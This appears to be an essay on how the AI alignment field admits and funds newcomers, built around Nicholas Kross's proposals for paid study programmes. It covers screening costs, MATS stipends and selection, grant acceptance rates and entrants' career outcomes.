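Kross wanted programmes outside universities that would pay people with "little legible evidence of their abilities" to study full-time. The organisers would use IQ or other tests to screen for whatever cannot be taught, and then teach the rest. Kross also wanted researchers to try many more unrelated approaches to alignment, which would take more people. But in September 2022 Kross added a link to Wentworth's explanation of why "just fund randos" is the wrong way to achieve this. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the screening, without which the programmes would be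 paying more or less random people.

Several readers thought something like this already existed. One pointed to CEEALAR, a charity that gives people free accommodation, food and a moderate stipend while they study or work on effective altruist projects. Kross was delighted and hoped others would copy it. Another reader asked about training programmes, said that many funders seemed willing to make small grants to people with few accomplishments, and asked whether Kross had applied for funding. Kross replied that scaling up the programmes would probably work well, but did not answer the question about funding. Someone else suggested teaching bright young people through scholarships or doctoral grants, instead of hiring only those prepared to work unpaid for years.

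A reader in a similar position told Kross that they were not alone. This reader was trying to have more energy to study alongside a nine-to-five job, rather than taking financial risks.

The most direct objection came from a reader of the EA Forum copy of *A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment As A Field*, who said Kross was "wildly underestimating" how easily competent people with no experience could get funding to learn, and called this a strength of the field. Kross answered "Big if true". They had noticed more contests and prizes for alignment work, and expected to concede the point completely soon.

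For 2022 the reader was mostly right, at least about people who applied. Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50.0% of those its managers fully evaluated. The two rates imply that the managers rejected about a quarter of applications without a full evaluation. These figures do not cover the cautious people Kross was worried about, who never applied. The fund was also becoming stricter, so Kross's complaint was fairer by the time they repeated it in 2023.

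The May 2023 essay got one comment on the EA Forum. The commenter was building a project for people who shared Kross's concerns and constraints, and offered to let Kross try it once it was usable. Kross's list of posts still showed only one comment on the essay in May 2026, so Kross had not replied publicly there by then.

### What tests would predict and cost

A test of general ability would probably predict how quickly someone can learn the mathematics, but it would be less useful for predicting whether they can choose a good problem. In another short post, Kross wrote that their hope for the field depended on between 1 and 20 people combining intelligence, conscientiousness, security mindset and a systematic way of working. Of these, only intelligence has a standard test that applicants can't easily fake.

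The cost depends mostly on how many applicants would ever become useful researchers. Nobody knows that number, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose that 2,200 people apply, roughly the number that MATS (2026) reports for its summer 2026 cohort, and that the test passes 70% of those who would succeed and 10% of those who would not. Everyone who passes then gets six months of funding at $6,400 a month, the rate that MATS offers for winter 2027.

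| | If 10% of applicants would succeed | If 2% would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed and pass the test | 154 | 31 |
| Would not succeed but pass the test | 198 | 216 |
| Would succeed but fail the test | 66 | 13 |
| Total stipends | $13.5 million | $9.5 million |
| Stipends per successful researcher | about $88,000 | about $310,000 |

Even with this fairly accurate test, most people admitted will not succeed, though it is still far better than no test. If the programme paid all 2,200 applicants and 10% succeeded, the stipends would come to $384,000 per successful researcher. But $13.5 million is more than the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in grants in the sixteen months to April 2023, and it does not include teachers, mentors or offices.

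A general test is unlikely to be this accurate for alignment research. The results from Baig and colleagues suggest that even experienced researchers often disagree about which proposal is better, so a test has no reliable target to predict.

The test would wrongly admit some quick puzzle-solvers with poor research judgement and some people who mainly wanted six months' pay, and wrongly refuse people who think well but slowly or who take it after a full day's work. Kross might have been wrongly refused, since they described their working memory as poor. Their school mathematics score suggests they would have passed a different test on a better day.

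If Kross is right that success depends on 20 people or fewer, wrongly refusing one of them is much worse than wrongly paying someone else for six months. That favors a low pass mark, but it would cost more and take up more of the mentors' time. A short paid trial seems a better solution than a harder test. CEEALAR's model also makes mistakes cheaper, since a room, meals and a moderate stipend cost less than a salary.

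### A wiki, a server and more recruits

Most of Kross's proposals from 2023 were cheaper. Kross listed things they thought the field was "dropping the ball" on, including a mathematics wiki, one central store of all knowledge about AI safety, and a search through existing mathematics for anything useful. They also wanted a Discord server where people could ask technical questions about alignment and earn "medals" for helpful answers. In a comment collected in *All of Nicholas Kross's Comments + Replies*, they suggested a "formalization office" that would check alignment researchers' results and write them as precise mathematics, so that nobody would have to wait months for a formal version of a result by Wentworth.

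The wiki and the central store would help people no programme had selected, and serving one more reader costs almost nothing. But Kross says they found Stampy, an existing question-and-answer project about AI safety, only by accident. Newcomers can overlook a new site just as easily, so making the existing ones easier to find might have helped more than building another.

The server is the most interesting of these ideas, because the medals would also have helped with selection. Selectors could easily have judged mathematical skill from a long record of correct, clear answers, and nobody would have had to publish a risky idea. The server would have suited someone who could manage twenty minutes in the evening but not a research paper. By 2026 the idea is much weaker, because AI models can write many of the answers, so the medals would no longer show what a person knew. Models can also do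 much of the work of a formalization office.

Kross also proposed recruiting child prodigies and people from mathematics, physics and computer science, including "not-quite-geniuses". This might well have improved the field's research, but it would not have helped people who already wanted to join and could not afford to. Kross would have been competing with the recruits for the same grants.

### Who pays for encouragement

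One LessWrong user explained the field's friendliness to newcomers by comparing it to investing. Nobody yet knows which approach to alignment will work, so even an unpromising researcher might be useful in an unexpected way. Investors back many startups for a similar reason, without believing any particular founder is doing the best thing for themselves. The user thought this was probably good overall, and hoped knowing it would make people feel less bad about failing to get a grant.

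The comparison also shows two problems with the arrangement. Investors give their startups money, but Kross was getting only the encouragement that goes with a long-shot bet. One large success can also make up for most of an investor's failures, whereas a person who spends three years failing to enter a field has no other careers to offset the loss.

One person who replied to the same question suggested that running a training programme may wear people down too, because they have to turn away more than half of the people they bring in. Judging strangers also takes time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that when an unknown person applies, "now I have to vet you", while taking someone he already knows is much easier. Preferring acquaintances makes sense for one small team, but if every small team does it, newcomers without friends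 in the field rarely get considered.

Money alone would not have solved the shortage of mentors. Soon after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruist causes, a researcher employed full-time in alignment argued that the field had plenty of short programmes for beginners but few organisations to hire them afterwards. Starting an organisation takes a senior researcher, and there were few. This researcher doubted that beginners working alone on grants would become senior, and warned that a failed spell of independent research looks worse on a CV than a mediocre doctorate. Another commenter replied that the best beginners could lead teams within a year or two, so training them was a way to end the shortage. Both views can be right only if beginners get supervision.

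One person did receive the kind of support Kross wanted, a Long-Term Future Fund grant, and left a cybersecurity job in autumn 2022 to spend a year learning to do alignment research. ChatGPT appeared two months later, and many other applicants entered the field. When the grant recipient described this, they had done some temporary work and reached the final interviews at large laboratories, but had no permanent job. Safety organisations told them that each opening attracted 400 to 700 applications. The recipient put their chances at one in 400 at best, and worried that continuing to try was leading them towards permanent unemployment.

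An average applicant has a one in 400 chance, but someone who reaches final interviews is well above average. Still, the grant had only postponed the difficulty. Möhn had also been given paid time and then failed to get more. A programme that pays for training without prior evidence should therefore tell people at the start how many of its graduates find work, and have a plan for those who don't. Some readers advised the grantee to use their security skills to protect AI systems from theft. Another suggested working three or four days a week in a normal job and spending the rest of the week on AI safety.

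### Entry in 2025 and 2026

MATS now offers much of the support Kross asked for, but only to people who pass a demanding selection process. For summer 2027, it offers a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing power for about twelve weeks, up from $15,000 and $12,000 for summer 2026. It also provides free housing and food, the two bills Kross mentioned in their first point. Applications open on 17 December 2026.

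According to MATS, more than 80% of participants also have their support extended by 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. Over a full year that comes to about $92,000, enough to replace many salaries. Participants now get several months to produce work before the organisers decide on the larger sum. This arrangement is close to the paid trial that would have suited Kross.

Getting into MATS is much harder than in 2023. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, nearly five times the 461 who applied for summer 2023. Transformer's much larger growth figure presumably starts from an earlier, smaller cohort. If MATS was still admitting a slightly larger share of applicants than Harvard, roughly 100 of the 2,200 got a place. To make more room, MATS began running three cohorts a year in autumn 2026.

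For summer 2026, MATS asked for a general application that should take one to two hours, so someone with a full-time job could finish it in an evening. Applicants who advanced then faced some combination of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the mentors they had chosen. Work tests improve on the screening Kross proposed because they resemble the job, but reference checks favour people who already have connections.

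Most MATS participants stay in the field. MATS reported that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and later reported 75% for those who finished before 2026. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that jobs have become scarcer, since the newer group includes people who have had less time to find one. Neither figure is strong evidence of the training's effect, because people who can beat more than twenty others to a place might have found work in the field anyway. The figures are even weaker evidence of what would happen to the applicants MATS rejects, and Kross's proposal was mainly meant for people like them.

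Some new money has gone to established research instead. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, launched a fund for alignment research in July 2025, and has since announced its first 60 grants and raised total support to £27 million. The grants pay for research projects, not a beginner's year of study, though they could help newcomers indirectly if the funded teams hire them.

Newcomers can also look for work outside research. In October 2025 a former technical researcher who now ran training programmes argued that too few people consider managing research, making grants, organising courses or leading an organisation. Organisations struggle to fill these jobs while thousands of people apply for research fellowships, the researcher wrote, and people who understand research are especially useful in them. Two commenters asked for numbers, which the essay didn't include, because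 such jobs are also open to the many people without a technical background and might be just as competitive. But in autumn 2026 MATS added a track for founders and people who build up the field, which suggests that its organisers also see a shortage.

This advice fits Kross quite well. They had led their university's effective altruism club, and they mostly complained about how the field was organised, a problem that someone has to be paid to fix. But following the advice would not have satisfied their wish to do theory.

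### What became of Kross's plan

In May 2023 Kross hoped to be doing technical alignment research full-time within a year or two. They took part in SERI MATS. In a later comment on another person's essay, Kross mentions "thinking through these issues in SERI-MATS" but does not say whether they went on from the online phase to the months of research in Berkeley.

In October 2025, Kross's profile on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective companion site to LessWrong, still read "Theoretical AI alignment (and relevant upskilling) in my free time". In January 2026, their EA Forum profile listed their job as software testing and described them as looking for technical or governance work in AI safety. Neither text is dated, and Kross may have written them years earlier.

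Kross's datable writing on the EA Forum stops sooner. In the newest post listed there by May 2026, from January 2024, Kross asks whether there is a principled way to warn the general public about AI. Around the end of 2024, Kross commented on whether the AI industry was heading for a financial crash, and concluded that a crash had become less likely because the incoming American administration had close ties to technology investors. These questions concern politics and persuasion rather than the theory of abstraction. Kross may have found paid alignment work without updating either profile, but nothing they posted there suggests it.
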